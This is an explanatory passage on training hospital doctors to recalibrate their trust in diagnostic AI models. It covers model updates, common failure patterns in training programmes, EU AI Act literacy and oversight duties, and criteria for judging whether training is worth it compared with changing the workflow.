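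Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that this made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point, beyond which accuracy fell more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the update to each user, with gains that varied widely between users. A hospital that buys its model can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for advance notice of updates and time to compare the versions.

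The comparison also provides cases for a refresher. Doctors need to see cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, so that they stop relying on the new version for cases like these. They also need to see cases that the new version has started getting right, so that they don't rely on it too little.

Raka and colleagues expect that as models improve, trainers will have to worry less about overtrust and more about reflexive distrust. They therefore recommend teaching people how to recalibrate rather than giving them a fixed list of failures. One exercise would be to give doctors 30 outputs from an unfamiliar version of a model, with the right answers, and ask them to work out where the model is weak. Nobody has yet shown that people who practise this adjust faster to the next update.

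### How programmes go wrong

A programme can fail in several ways that a single score would hide.

| Fault | How it shows in the data | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| General distrust | Doctors accept fewer wrong outputs but also fewer right ones, so c rises and d′ hardly moves | Practise on more right outputs and discuss wrongly rejected ones |
| Learning only the planted errors | d′ rises on practised kinds of error but not on the held-back kind or on real errors found by audits | Add more kinds of error and replace familiar examples |
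| Ritual checking | Verification scores rise but d′ doesn't, and doctors spend no longer on sources that contradict the model than on those that agree with it | Have doctors write down what each source shows |
| Care only during tests | Trained doctors do well in announced tests but no better than untrained ones in unannounced drills | Judge the programme by the drills and reduce the time pressure at work |
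| An outdated lesson | After an update, doctors do worse on cases where the model's answer has changed but as well as before on the rest | Run a refresher on the changed cases |

Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. Doctors may try equally hard in drills and tests but do worse in drills because the ward is busier than the test room, so comparing them with untrained doctors in the same drills is more useful than looking at the drop itself. A low score on the held-back kind of error may also mean that it is harder to spot, which the control group's score would show.

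### What European law asks

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed the AI Act's requirement on AI literacy from 27 July 2026. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, considering what those people know and where they will use the systems, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Previously, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026).

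The Act covers automation bias in a separate part that applies only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

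The 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device will usually fall in the second group. None of these articles requires testing how people rely on AI, so a hospital could meet its literacy duty with a course that doesn't change how its doctors use AI.

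### When to call it a success, and when to change the workflow

The hospital should choose its criteria before the baseline test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. The training has succeeded if:

- six months later, without prompts on the screen, trained doctors have a higher d′ on new cases than untrained ones, by more than the margin of error;
- any increase in the right outputs they reject stays within a limit set in advance;
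- unannounced drills or audits of ordinary work show an improvement too;
- the total harm falls at the model's real error rate, including the harm caused by delays.

If trainees do not improve on the kind of error held back from training, the hospital can still claim success for the kinds it trained them on, but not for AI errors in general.

The last criterion can change whether the training is judged worthwhile. Suppose training cuts the share of wrong outputs that doctors accept from 58% to 42%, but raises the share of right outputs they reject from 5% to 6%. If the model is wrong in 2% of 10,000 outputs, trained doctors accept 32 fewer wrong outputs and reject 98 more right ones. The training is then worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the model is wrong in only 0.1% of outputs, they accept one or two fewer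 wrong outputs and reject about 100 more right ones, so accepting a wrong output would have to be more than 60 times as harmful for the training to be worthwhile.

When errors are that rare, changing the workflow for the risky cases is often better than training everyone to be vigilant. The same is true when the trainer can state the lesson as a rule that software could apply. If the model is unreliable for patients with pacemakers, the hospital can hide the model's suggestions for those patients instead of teaching 60 doctors to ignore the suggestions.

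Training is also a poor choice when doctors lack the time, evidence or knowledge to check an output. The hospital could display the source next to the model's output, send the case to a specialist, or stop using the model for that task. If a single miss could kill someone, the safeguard shouldn't depend on anyone remembering their training. A rule that every adult with unexplained chest pain gets an ECG and a troponin test, whatever the model's output, would have protected the junior doctor's patient, though it would also lead to some unnecessary tests.
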